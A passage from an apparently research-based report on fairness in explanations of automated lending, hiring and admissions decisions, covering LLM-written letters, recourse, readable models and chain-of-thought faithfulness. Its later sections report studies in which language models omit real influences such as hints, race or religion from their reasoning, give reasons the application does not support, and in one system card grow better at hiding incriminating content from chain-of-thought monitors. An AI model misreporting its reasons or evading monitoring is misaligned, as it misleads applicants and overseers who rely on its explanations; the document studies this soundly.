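The disparities in faithfulness came mainly from the language models' assumptions about particular facts. In the employment data, having one to five years' experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, apparently reflecting an assumption that employers prefer more experience. This error affected women more often because 53% of the women and 26% of the men had that much experience. The letters correctly stated whether the most important input counted for or against the employee for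 37% of women and 70% of men.

Younger employees had the same problem. When the researchers relabelled them as older, the share of letters with the right direction only fell from 34% to 32%. The language model was making the same mistake about everyone with that amount of experience, so hiding people's age or sex would not have fixed it. Withholding the attributes even lowered the share of facts about women that GPT-4o mini stated correctly, from 95.6% to 84.2%.

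More faithful models avoided these errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right direction for 98.6% of the inputs and GPT-4.1 for 94.4%, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4o mini. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor GPT-4.1 had a significant disparity in faithfulness. Both are now well behind the best models, so this problem is likely to shrink for lenders that pay for a good model. It may persist for lenders that run small models on their own computers to keep applicants' data private.

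Disclosing a protected attribute caused different problems, including in the most faithful model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants, but 12% of white ones, that race and gender played no part in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share of them told this fell to 10%.

These assurances were true, but they took up space in the letters. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the inputs outside the top three when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had access to their race, and 28.0% when it did not. These inputs were not among the main reasons for the decision, so it is debatable how much the applicants lost.

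Some statements about protected attributes were false. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 27.9% of letters to students in poor health and 1.8% of letters to other students. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome, although the model that made the decision had not used it. A student could reasonably read such a letter as an admission of discrimination.

The differences in tone were smaller. The researchers counted positive and negative words and scored each letter from −1 to 1. GPT-4.1's letters scored 0.37 for boys and 0.44 for girls, and relabelling the girls as boys reduced their letters' score to 0.36. The word list was designed for product reviews, and nobody tested whether readers would notice the difference.

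The only setup with no significant disparity between groups used one of the two most faithful models and withheld the protected attributes. With only 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed smaller disparities. It also used only one prompt template, so other instructions might produce different results.

### Justifications when only the name changes

Some organisations may ask a language model to justify a decision without giving it any SHAP values. For *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) wrote 80 pairs of prompts about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. The two prompts in each pair described the same situation and decision, but used names or other details that suggested different groups. Five language models explained each decision, giving 400 pairs of explanations.

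Veldanda reports significant disparities on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading difficulty. But the test used the absolute difference within each pair, which is positive whenever two texts differ at all, and almost any change to a prompt can alter the wording of the answer. Measuring how much of the difference was due to group membership would also require pairs of names from the same group.

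Signed differences are more informative because random variation tends to cancel out. Only four of the 25 that Veldanda reports were significant. Explanations for women were 17.3 words longer than those for men and contained 1.25 more distinct reasons. Explanations for Muslims contained 1.55 fewer reasons than those for Christians and were slightly harder to read, but this comparison used only eight situations. None of the five measures differed significantly by race in this analysis.

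The study's measure of faithfulness is only a proxy. Veldanda asked each model to justify the opposite decision as well, and then calculated

1 − cosine similarity of the two explanations,

where the similarity compares numerical representations of their meaning. A high value means that the explanation changes a lot when the decision changes. It does not show that the explanation gives the real reasons. In this experiment the language models had not made the decisions at all, so there was no reasoning of their own for them to report. Whether they report it truthfully when they do decide is a separate question.

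Telling the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, reduced the disparity on this measure by 78–95%. Veldanda notes that this could mean the explanations became equally responsive to the decision or equally generic. The same instructions did not significantly reduce differences in length or tone.

### The cost of following the advice

Counterfactual explanations can be equally accurate for two groups but much more useful to one. Suppose the lender correctly tells two refused applicants that it would have approved them with 500 euros more in their accounts. The first can save 250 euros a month and qualifies in two months, while the second can save 50 euros a month and needs ten. If people in B generally have less to spare, they will generally need longer to follow the same advice.

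Recourse is the chance to reverse a decision by acting on such advice. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) measures how much more effort recourse takes for a historically disadvantaged group than for others, with zero meaning no extra effort. Effort can mean the size of the changes or the number of inputs that have to change. Either way, the two savers' effort would count as equal, because both have to change one input by 500 euros. To capture the difference between them, the lender would need to measure effort in months of saving or as a share of income.

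Comparing only people who were refused also leaves out how many there are. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) therefore averages the cost over everyone in a group. If approved applicants have a cost of zero, the average is

cost per applicant = refusal rate × average cost among those refused.

The imaginary lender from the earlier example refuses 19.8% of applicants in group A and 57% in group B. Suppose refused applicants in both groups need 1,000 euros more on average to be accepted. Comparing only refused applicants then shows no disparity. But averaged over all applicants, with accepted applicants counted as needing nothing more, the amount is 198 euros in A and 570 euros in B. Disparities in the paper's experiments also became substantially larger after accounting for acceptance rates.

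By this measure, the lender could also reduce the burden by approving more of the people who would repay. Of the 570 people it refuses in B, 210 would have repaid. If it could identify and approve them, and the average cost for those still refused stayed the same, the cost per applicant in B would fall to 360 euros, even if the advice stayed the same.

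## What directly readable models explain and what they leave out

Post-hoc explanations can be less accurate for some groups than for others because a separate method has to approximate the model. A lender can avoid this by using a model that people can read directly, since its rules are also the explanation. Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use such models whenever a decision seriously affects someone's life.

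### The case against explained black boxes

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. She objects to explaining such models mainly because an explanation cannot match the model everywhere. If it did, a lender could discard the model and use the explanation instead. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and readers can't tell which people those are.

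This argument works well against surrogates, which try to reproduce a model's decisions, but it is less convincing against counterfactual explanations. "We would have approved a loan of 38 months" can be exactly true of a neural network, although it leaves out nearly everything about how the network works. A post-hoc explanation of a complex model can therefore be true even though it must be incomplete. Still, Günther and colleagues partly support Rudin by conjecturing that only a model that is already simple can have useful explanations for all its decisions.

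Rudin also has practical objections. COMPAS, the program that scores defendants, uses more than 130 answers. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, and the mistakes are independent, 73% of defendants would have at least one error in their record. If the program used three answers, 3% would. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, they could see the omission and allow for it.

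Rudin is less persuasive about ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. The journalists fitted a formula that included race, and she rightly says that this did not show that COMPAS itself used race. But their main finding, the racial difference in false positive rates, did not depend on that formula, because they calculated it from COMPAS scores and later arrests.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She accepts that readable models can take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies may earn less if they cannot keep their models secret.

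### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions more. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO, she reports, readable models did as well as black boxes. One of them was an additive model, with a separate curve for each input:

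score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

Some additive models include terms for pairs of inputs, like f₃ here. A reader can plot every term. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

Larger comparisons have more mixed results. The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) includes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a modern additive model. The figures below are the chance that a tuned model ranks a randomly chosen person with the outcome above a randomly chosen person without it.

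| Prediction | Linear model | EBM | Best tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer leaves a bank | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.874 |
| Diabetes patient returns to hospital | 0.648 | 0.662 | 0.671 |
| Employee should get access to a resource | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.883 |

On a credit default dataset, EBM scored 0.865 and the best models 0.867, so a lender would have given up very little performance by choosing the readable model. The gap was much larger for employee access, perhaps because the right decision depends on combinations of role, department and manager. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs jointly, but remain competitive on small datasets.

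Black boxes have also improved since Rudin wrote. Tabular foundation models learn from many tables in advance and can then make predictions on a new one without the usual training. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on one such model, lists Elo ratings for 99 methods on TabArena's 51 datasets as of October 2026. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a bigger lead means more frequent wins. Tuned linear models score 949 and tuned EBMs 1,220, compared with 1,368 for LightGBM, a popular method that combines many decision trees, and 1,781 for the foundation model TabFM. By the usual Elo formula, TabFM should beat tuned EBMs on about 96% of datasets. But Elo counts a win by 0.002 the same as a win by 0.04. Rudin's claim therefore holds well for this credit data, but not for tables in general.

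In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods for building readable models on 216 datasets. They found no stable ranking of the methods for yes/no predictions, so a lender would have to try several. Methods that look for the smallest possible model took significantly longer to train.

An average loss of accuracy can also hide a larger loss for one group. Like the simple model with one weight for job tenure, an additive model without pair terms has to use the same tenure curve for permanent employees and seasonal workers, even if the form asks what kind of work people do. Adding a term that combines tenure and type of work would solve this and keep the model readable.

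### Scorecards and linear models

Rudin gives an example of a scorecard that an algorithm built to predict whether someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison. It starts at zero and adds or subtracts single points. Two or more prior arrests add a point, as does being 18 to 24 on release, while being 40 or older subtracts one. Each total corresponds to a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)).

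A 24-year-old with two prior arrests and no other points scores 2, which means a risk of 73%. At 25, the same person would score 1, for a risk of 50%. This is the whole calculation, so the explanation is faithful and complete.

The weights are harder to interpret when inputs are correlated. Suppose everyone in the lender's records pays 20% of their income in tax. With both amounts in thousands of euros, these formulas give every borrower the same score:

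- 0.01 × income
- 0.05 × tax
- 0.02 × income − 0.05 × tax

The third formula deducts points for paying tax. A letter that reported this would be faithful to the formula, but the applicant might conclude that paying less tax would help them get a loan. Correlations in real data are rarely perfect, so training produces a single set of weights, but a few new records can change those weights a lot or even reverse a sign. If income and neighbourhood are strongly correlated, which one the letters mention may depend on chance.

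### Rule lists and small decision trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first match determines the result. Rudin presents one that an algorithm called CORELS learned from the Florida data on COMPAS:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
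3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list had similar error rates to COMPAS. Anyone can see, and object, that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. Its effect on racial groups is less visible. The list does not mention race, but Rudin notes that age and criminal history correlate with race in all her datasets. To find out whether the false positive rates differ by race, someone would still have to compare the list's predictions with actual arrests for each racial group.

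A small decision tree works similarly, with a path of questions leading to each decision. If a tree has 200 conditions, a person can still follow their own path, but few people could understand the whole tree. CORELS keeps its lists short by minimising

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules.

With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per rule, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the overall error rate by at least one percentage point. This can disadvantage small groups. If group B makes up a tenth of the records, a rule that affects only B has to reduce B's error rate by at least ten percentage points. The shorter list is easier to read partly because it leaves out how B differs from the rest of the records.

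### Attention weights

Many language models use attention weights to combine information from different words, and people often read a high weight as a sign that the word was important. The weights are part of the model's actual computation, but only a part. In a simplified form, one attention step computes

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …,

where a is a word's weight and v is the information it contributes. If one word has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, the output is 0.5, and all of it comes from the word with the lower weight. Real models repeat this step many times. After the first few, the position of a word also holds information from other words, so a weight on that position no longer refers to that word alone.

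Attention weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether a word counted for or against a decision. In Rudin's example from image recognition, maps of the network's focus for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph of a dog. Wang and colleagues cite research in which developers trained models to give sensitive words little importance in explanations, which hid the models' bias. Attention is therefore better treated as a clue to check than as an intrinsic explanation.

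### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. Rudin describes one that identifies birds. It might match a bird's head, throat and feathers to those of clay-coloured sparrows, then add up the weighted similarities to get a score for that species. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on, though harder to train.

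The weighted sum is the real calculation, but the similarity scores it adds up come from a neural network that people can't read. Two patches might look alike to a person because of the feathers but score as similar because of the lighting. In medicine, a prototype could expose an obvious shortcut. Rudin mentions a network that relied on the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine, and a doctor would notice a prototype showing that word. But a model can also pick up subtle signs of a patient's sex or race that are spread across the whole image. These could affect every similarity score without being recognisable in any prototype.

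### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "stable employment" or "low debt", and then decides using only those predictions. The second stage can be as simple as a scorecard. Staff can correct a concept that the model got wrong and rerun the second stage, which they cannot do with most black boxes.

A concept score can carry information that its name does not suggest. Suppose the lender's model scores employment stability from 0 to 1 and approves applicants who score at least 0.85.

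| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stable employment | 0.90 (approved) | 0.80 (refused) |
| Unstable employment | 0.20 (refused) | 0.10 (refused) |

If an auditor counts scores above 0.5 as "stable", the model identifies stable employment correctly for everyone. But the exact score also reveals the applicant's group, and the lender refuses everyone in group B. The refusal letters would correctly report a stability score below 0.85, so applicants would think the problem was their job.

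Training can cause this leakage unintentionally, because a model that learns the concepts and the decision together gains accuracy by passing on extra information. A developer can check for leakage by rounding the concept scores to yes or no before the second stage. In the example, the model would then approve everyone with stable employment. In practice, rounding may also make the model less accurate, especially if the list of concepts leaves out something important.

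### A complete explanation of an unequal scorecard

Even a model with none of these problems can treat groups unequally. Suppose the lender gives one point for each "yes" and approves everyone with at least two points:

- Is your income at least 30,000 euros a year?
- Have you avoided late payments for the past two years?
- Have you lived at your current address for at least three years?

An applicant from B has enough income, but she paid a bill late last year and moved recently. The lender sends her the full scorecard and tells her that she needed two points and received one, for her income. Because this explanation leaves nothing out, she can check the calculation, see what would have changed the decision and work out the result for any other applicant.

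Suppose that 1,000 people from each group apply. In each group, 400 people get both points for income and payments, 400 get exactly one, and 200 get neither. The address question therefore matters only for the 400 with one point. People in B more often rent and have to move, so only 120 of these 400 have lived at their address for three years, compared with 320 of the 400 in A. The lender approves 720 people in A and 520 in B, an impact ratio of 0.72.

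The scorecard has no question about group membership, but the address question acts as a proxy for it. Readers who know that people in group B move more often might suspect this. They could not work out the ratio from the scorecard alone, because it also depends on who applies.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

The address question does help predict repayment, so the lender might argue that it needs the question. But another question might work just as well. Suppose the lender instead asks whether applicants have savings worth at least one month's income. These are the results for the 400 people in each group whose decision depends on the third question.

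| | Address: A | Address: B | Savings: A | Savings: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 210 | 90 | 150 | 150 |
| Approved, would not repay | 110 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Refused, would repay | 30 | 150 | 90 | 90 |
| Refused, would not repay | 50 | 130 | 90 | 90 |

Both scorecards give the correct decision for 480 of these 800 people, and both lead to the same number of approved loans and defaults. But when the scorecard includes the savings question, the lender approves 620 people in each group, and the impact ratio rises from 0.72 to 1.0. Some applicants get a different decision, and others are refused for a different reason.

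A Rashomon set is the group of models that perform about as well as the best one. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. These sets can be large because data are limited. With 2,000 test records and an accuracy of around 75%, chance typically shifts the measured accuracy by about one percentage point, so a lender often can't tell which of several similarly accurate models is best.

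Rudin argues for readable models on the grounds that a large set of accurate models probably includes one that people can read. But the set may include many readable models. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) shows additive models that predict demand for shared bicycles about equally well, although their curves look different. Rudin accepts that a small change in the data can lead an algorithm to choose a completely different model, but she sees a benefit in this because experts can then choose the model they find easiest to understand.

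A refused applicant can see from a readable model which rule the lender applied, but not whether the lender had to use that rule. "You have not lived at your address long enough" can be a faithful and complete explanation even if an equally accurate scorecard that did not use time at address would have approved her.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The same fact gives lenders a way to reduce disparities. A search could work like this:

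1. Train many models with different inputs and settings.
2. Keep those whose accuracy is close enough to the best.
3. Compare selection rates and error rates between groups, and choose the model with the smallest disparity.
4. Test that model on new records.

The last step matters because the smallest gap among hundreds of models is probably due partly to luck. The lender needs to know each person's group to make the comparison, but the final model doesn't need that information as an input.

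The search also works for black boxes, but readable models make it easier to check whether the replacement relies on another questionable input. Relying on savings, for instance, might be unfair to people who support relatives abroad, even if the overall rates for A and B are equal.

A less discriminatory model can still make some people worse off. Switching from address to savings prevents 60 wrongful refusals in B but causes 60 more in A. The two scorecards are equally accurate and may be equally profitable, so the lender has to decide how to distribute the errors between A and B.

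The law may give it a reason, since a US employer can be liable under Title VII if it refuses to adopt an equally effective selection procedure with less disparate impact. Regulation B's effects test gave lenders a similar incentive until 2026. The Justice Department's criticism of the Uniform Guidelines may now also lead some companies to fear that choosing a model for its effect on racial groups could itself count as discrimination.

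## What language models omit when they explain their own decisions

A lender could give the whole application to a language model and ask it to reason in writing before approving or refusing the loan. This written reasoning, or chain of thought, can be as easy to read as a scorecard. But unlike a scorecard, which is the calculation that produces the score, a chain of thought is text that the model generates on the way to its decision, and it can leave out something that changed the outcome.

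### Why the reasoning can be incomplete

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes each token from all the text so far. That text includes the application as well as the reasoning the model has written, so the final "approve" or "refuse" depends on both.

An applicant's name can affect a model's decision in two ways. It can directly change the model's probabilities for the final word, which states the decision, without affecting the written reasoning. It can also affect the reasoning itself, for example by making the model more likely to call a debt ratio of 40% "manageable" than "worrying". The decision then follows from the reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't mention the name's influence.

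Researchers can test whether a model depends on its reasoning by altering that reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors and measures their effect on what the model writes next. If replacing "manageable" with "worrying" turns an approval into a refusal, the decision depends on the reasoning. The test does not show why the model wrote "manageable", so reasoning can be necessary for a decision and still be incomplete. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept generating reasoning long after they had settled on an answer, so reasoning can also be unnecessary.

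### The paired test

Since nobody can see an omission by reading the text, researchers change the application and compare the results:

1. Write two versions of an application that differ in one attribute, such as a first name that suggests the applicant's sex.
2. Have the model reason about each version and decide.
3. Collect the pairs in which the decision flips.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those pairs gives the attribute as a reason.

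A language model that reads a whole CV or letter can usually infer the applicant's sex from names, pronouns or membership of a women's society. Swapping the applicant's sex can therefore test whether it affects the model's decision, which the same swap cannot do for a scoring model that never receives the applicant's sex.

One flipped pair is weak evidence, because many language models pick words partly at random and can decide the same application differently on two occasions. Random flips should go in both directions about equally often. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the woman's version, and c the number in which it approves only the man's. McNemar's test calculates

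z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Suppose the lender tests 1,000 pairs, and 60 flips favour the woman and 30 favour the man. Then z is 30/√90, or about 3.2, above the usual limit of 1.96. The approval rates differ by three percentage points. The 910 pairs with matching decisions do not affect z.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models could give answers that matched social stereotypes and justify them with other details, without mentioning the stereotypes. They also put patterns in the prompt, such as example questions whose correct answer was always the first option. These patterns influenced the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

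Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built on this method in 2025. Its researchers inserted a hint about the answer into a question and, when the model used the hint, checked whether it mentioned this in its reasoning. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so detailed reasoning is not evidence that a model has disclosed everything that influenced its answer.

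Young ran similar tests on 12 models with downloadable weights and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. He also compared the reasoning models write before answering with the answers they give users. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though answers are also shorter and leave out much else. Either way, an applicant who received only the final answer would learn less than a lender that kept the reasoning.

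Measured rates of acknowledgement depend heavily on who judges the text. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a report on a project at Redwood Research, could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. An older judging model found much less acknowledgement than a newer one in the same transcripts. This makes rates hard to compare across studies, though comparisons within one study are safer.

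The Redwood project tested thirty models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models from 2026. Every model followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely mentioned it. But OpenAI releases only summaries of its newest models' reasoning, which might have left out some of the mentions.

All thirty models acknowledged hints more often when the hint was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 points. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes reached the right answer without the hint, but it was still 19 points after the researchers removed the questions where this had happened. The rest probably arose because a model can justify a correct answer with good arguments instead of mentioning the hint. A model could do the same with a borderline loan application, since there are reasonable arguments for either decision.

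Newer models can reveal less in their written reasoning than older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. These results concern misconduct such as sabotage, and most come from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so they are only indirect evidence about bias in lending.

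A hint is also easier to notice than most signs of a person's background. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found that reasoning models still struggled to mention cues that the prompt did not state overtly. Omissions also occur without planted cues. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) searches for changes to ordinary prompts that alter a model's behaviour, and reports cases in which the reasoning left out important parts of the decision.

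### Interview decisions with realistic prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested hiring decisions on 111 information technology CVs, changing the names to suggest different races and genders. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. The instructions seemed to work with short, simple prompts, where interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by at most about two percentage points in the four open models.

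The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for the model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Gaps reached 12 points across the study and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted the praise for diversity from the description of Meta's culture, so that praise does not seem to explain the gaps' direction.

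Asking for reasoning before the decision removed the racial gap in three commercial models in the Meta setting. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning behind the biased decisions for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither check found any mention of race or gender. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4 chose to interview Black and female candidates 10–11% more often, and its decision flipped for 63 CVs. Its reasoning did not acknowledge a demographic factor for any of them.

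The instructions not to discriminate may have contributed to this omission. A model warned about discrimination law may avoid mentioning race even when race still affects its decision. Employers are likely to include such warnings, so the finding is relevant to them, but it does not show how often models would mention race without one.

### A systematic search for unverbalized bias

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of what to test. They call a factor an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

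- Adding or removing the factor shifts the model's decisions significantly in one direction, by McNemar's test.
- Among the pairs in which the decision flips, the reasoning cites the factor as a justification in no more than 30%.

"Bias" here means any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. An explanation counts as citing a fact from the application if it dismisses the fact as irrelevant, but not if it only repeats it.

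Their program prompts a language model with 30 applications to list factors that might influence a decision, then has it write versions of the applications with and without each factor. It drops a factor if the versions also differ in other ways, or if the tested model already cites that factor in more than 30% of its ordinary decisions. It then runs the paired test on the remaining factors, using growing samples. To limit false alarms, the program divides the 5% significance level by the number of factors it tests. With 50 factors, for example, each would need a p-value below 0.001.

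Arcuschin and colleagues ran the program on seven models: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. All are now well behind the best models. Each model decided whom to interview for a software engineering job, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university. Most of the effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points.

| Task | Applications | Models with an unverbalized gender bias | Models with an unverbalized race or ethnicity bias | Range of all effects |
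|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 points |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1.5–6.0 points |
| Admissions | 1,500 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 points |

All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favoured minority applicants. The program also found factors that earlier studies had not tested. Both Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved more loans for applicants who seemed proficient in English, and the Gemma models favoured applications in formal language. QwQ-32B preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require Spanish.

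In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one version of a loan application and refused another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan, but as a concern outweighed by good credit when it approved it. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

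A factor might count as unverbalized under the 30% threshold even if the model's reasoning were perfectly faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues report a p-value of just under one in a million for the religion effect. Under McNemar's test, this implies that about 350 decisions flipped, some 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130 were random, about 130 of the flips in the other direction probably were too, which leaves about 90 due to religion, or a quarter of the total. Perfectly faithful reasoning might then cite religion in only a quarter of the flipped pairs, which is below the threshold. The actual rate was about half that, so the reasoning probably did omit religion in many cases, but falling below the threshold does not prove it.

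Two checks support the method. In the first, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a Gemma model to favour certain applicants and either hide the preference or state it openly. The program found 85% of the hidden preferences and correctly excluded all the open ones. In the second, the automatic judge agreed with human readers on whether the reasoning cited a factor in 84% of 100 samples. The judge more often reported a citation that wasn't there than missed one that was, so the program probably excluded some real cases of unverbalized bias.

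The program can find only the factors that a language model suggests, and its strict statistical tests will miss small effects. The versions may also differ in unintended ways. In the religion example, the applicant with a Hindu affiliation was called Miguel Garcia, an unusual combination that could itself have affected the decision. The loan and admissions files were synthetic, and the hiring task covered only one occupation.

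### Which groups gain and lose

Other studies find that models favour women when they screen candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports this for five models that read Japanese CVs, and telling the models to disregard names and gender did not remove the effect. But the direction of the bias can change with the country, the groups and the question. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models CVs without names for jobs in Singapore. The CVs for each job were identical except for languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Versions that suggested Chinese and white men did best overall, and those that suggested Malay and Indian candidates did worst.

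Tan and colleagues also asked the models for a short rationale before each verdict. When the models compared two CVs directly, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points. The effect varied between models and was not significant, so the rationales may not have caused the increase, but they didn't reliably make decisions fairer.

A model can also favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five older models estimate salaries from 2,484 CVs. The estimates were 1.0–2.8% higher for the male versions of the CVs, which also used different descriptions, such as "technical" instead of "understanding". When the descriptions were the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in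 only one of four playing a senior expert. An employer that tested only its model's interview recommendations would not detect a difference in the model's salary estimates.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, which tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times, using CVs that stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. Twenty of the models had gone through post-training, which uses selected examples and human preferences to turn a predictor of text into an assistant. After accounting for qualifications, these 20 models chose women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than white candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled candidates.

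In ten comparisons, the researchers could also test the same model before and after post-training. Converting their estimates into selection rates gives these approximate differences:

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 2.6% more often | 13.5% more often |
| Black candidates compared with white candidates | 1.9% more often | 10.0% more often |
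| Disabled candidates compared with others | 3.4% less often | 8.4% less often |

Post-training made the models respond more strongly to gender, race and disability, but also to everything else. Before post-training, their choices had almost nothing to do with qualifications. Afterwards, the weights on qualifications were 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. The effects of gender and race became about five times as large, and the disability penalty became two and a half times as large. Relative to the effect of qualifications, the advantages of women and Black candidates therefore grew slightly, while the penalty for disabled candidates shrank.

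Wang, Shen and Thaler suggest that post-training data explains why the models treat disability differently from gender and race. In the safety examples used to train the open model Olmo 3, conversations that supported equal standing for disabled people were 34% rarer than similar conversations about gender and 40% rarer than those about race. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by retraining the model with more such examples. The models penalised disability less than people did. In experiments with invented applications, human employers gave disabled candidates 41% fewer positive responses and Black candidates 32% fewer. The models in the study returned only the number of the candidate they chose, so the results do not show whether their reasoning would have mentioned disability.

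### Reasons that the application does not support

Besides omitting a real influence, a model can give a reason it had no basis for. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications that US lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a second version of each, replacing the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's own details stayed the same. Four small language models decided on both versions and picked reasons from the nine standard categories that lenders report to the US government.

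Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the versions set in white neighbourhoods. Unlike in the loan study by Arcuschin and colleagues, the models here disadvantaged minorities, possibly because the applications described where people lived instead of who they were.

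The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at nearly the same rate, so an audit of its decisions would have found little wrong. But among New York applicants whom it refused either way, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 2.6 when it was white. It chose the category "other" for 51.3% of these applicants when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 7.7% when it was white. US rules require specific reasons, and an applicant cannot check or correct a reason listed as "other".

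A model adapted for finance cited credit history for 52.6% of refused applicants when their addresses were in Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, and for 45.9% of the same people when their addresses were changed to white ones. The applications contained no information on credit history. The prompt also asked for the decision before the reasons, so the reasons could not have influenced it.

Instructions against discrimination did not reliably help. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap in refusal rates from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A reminder of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act increased the unequal use of "other" in three of the four models.

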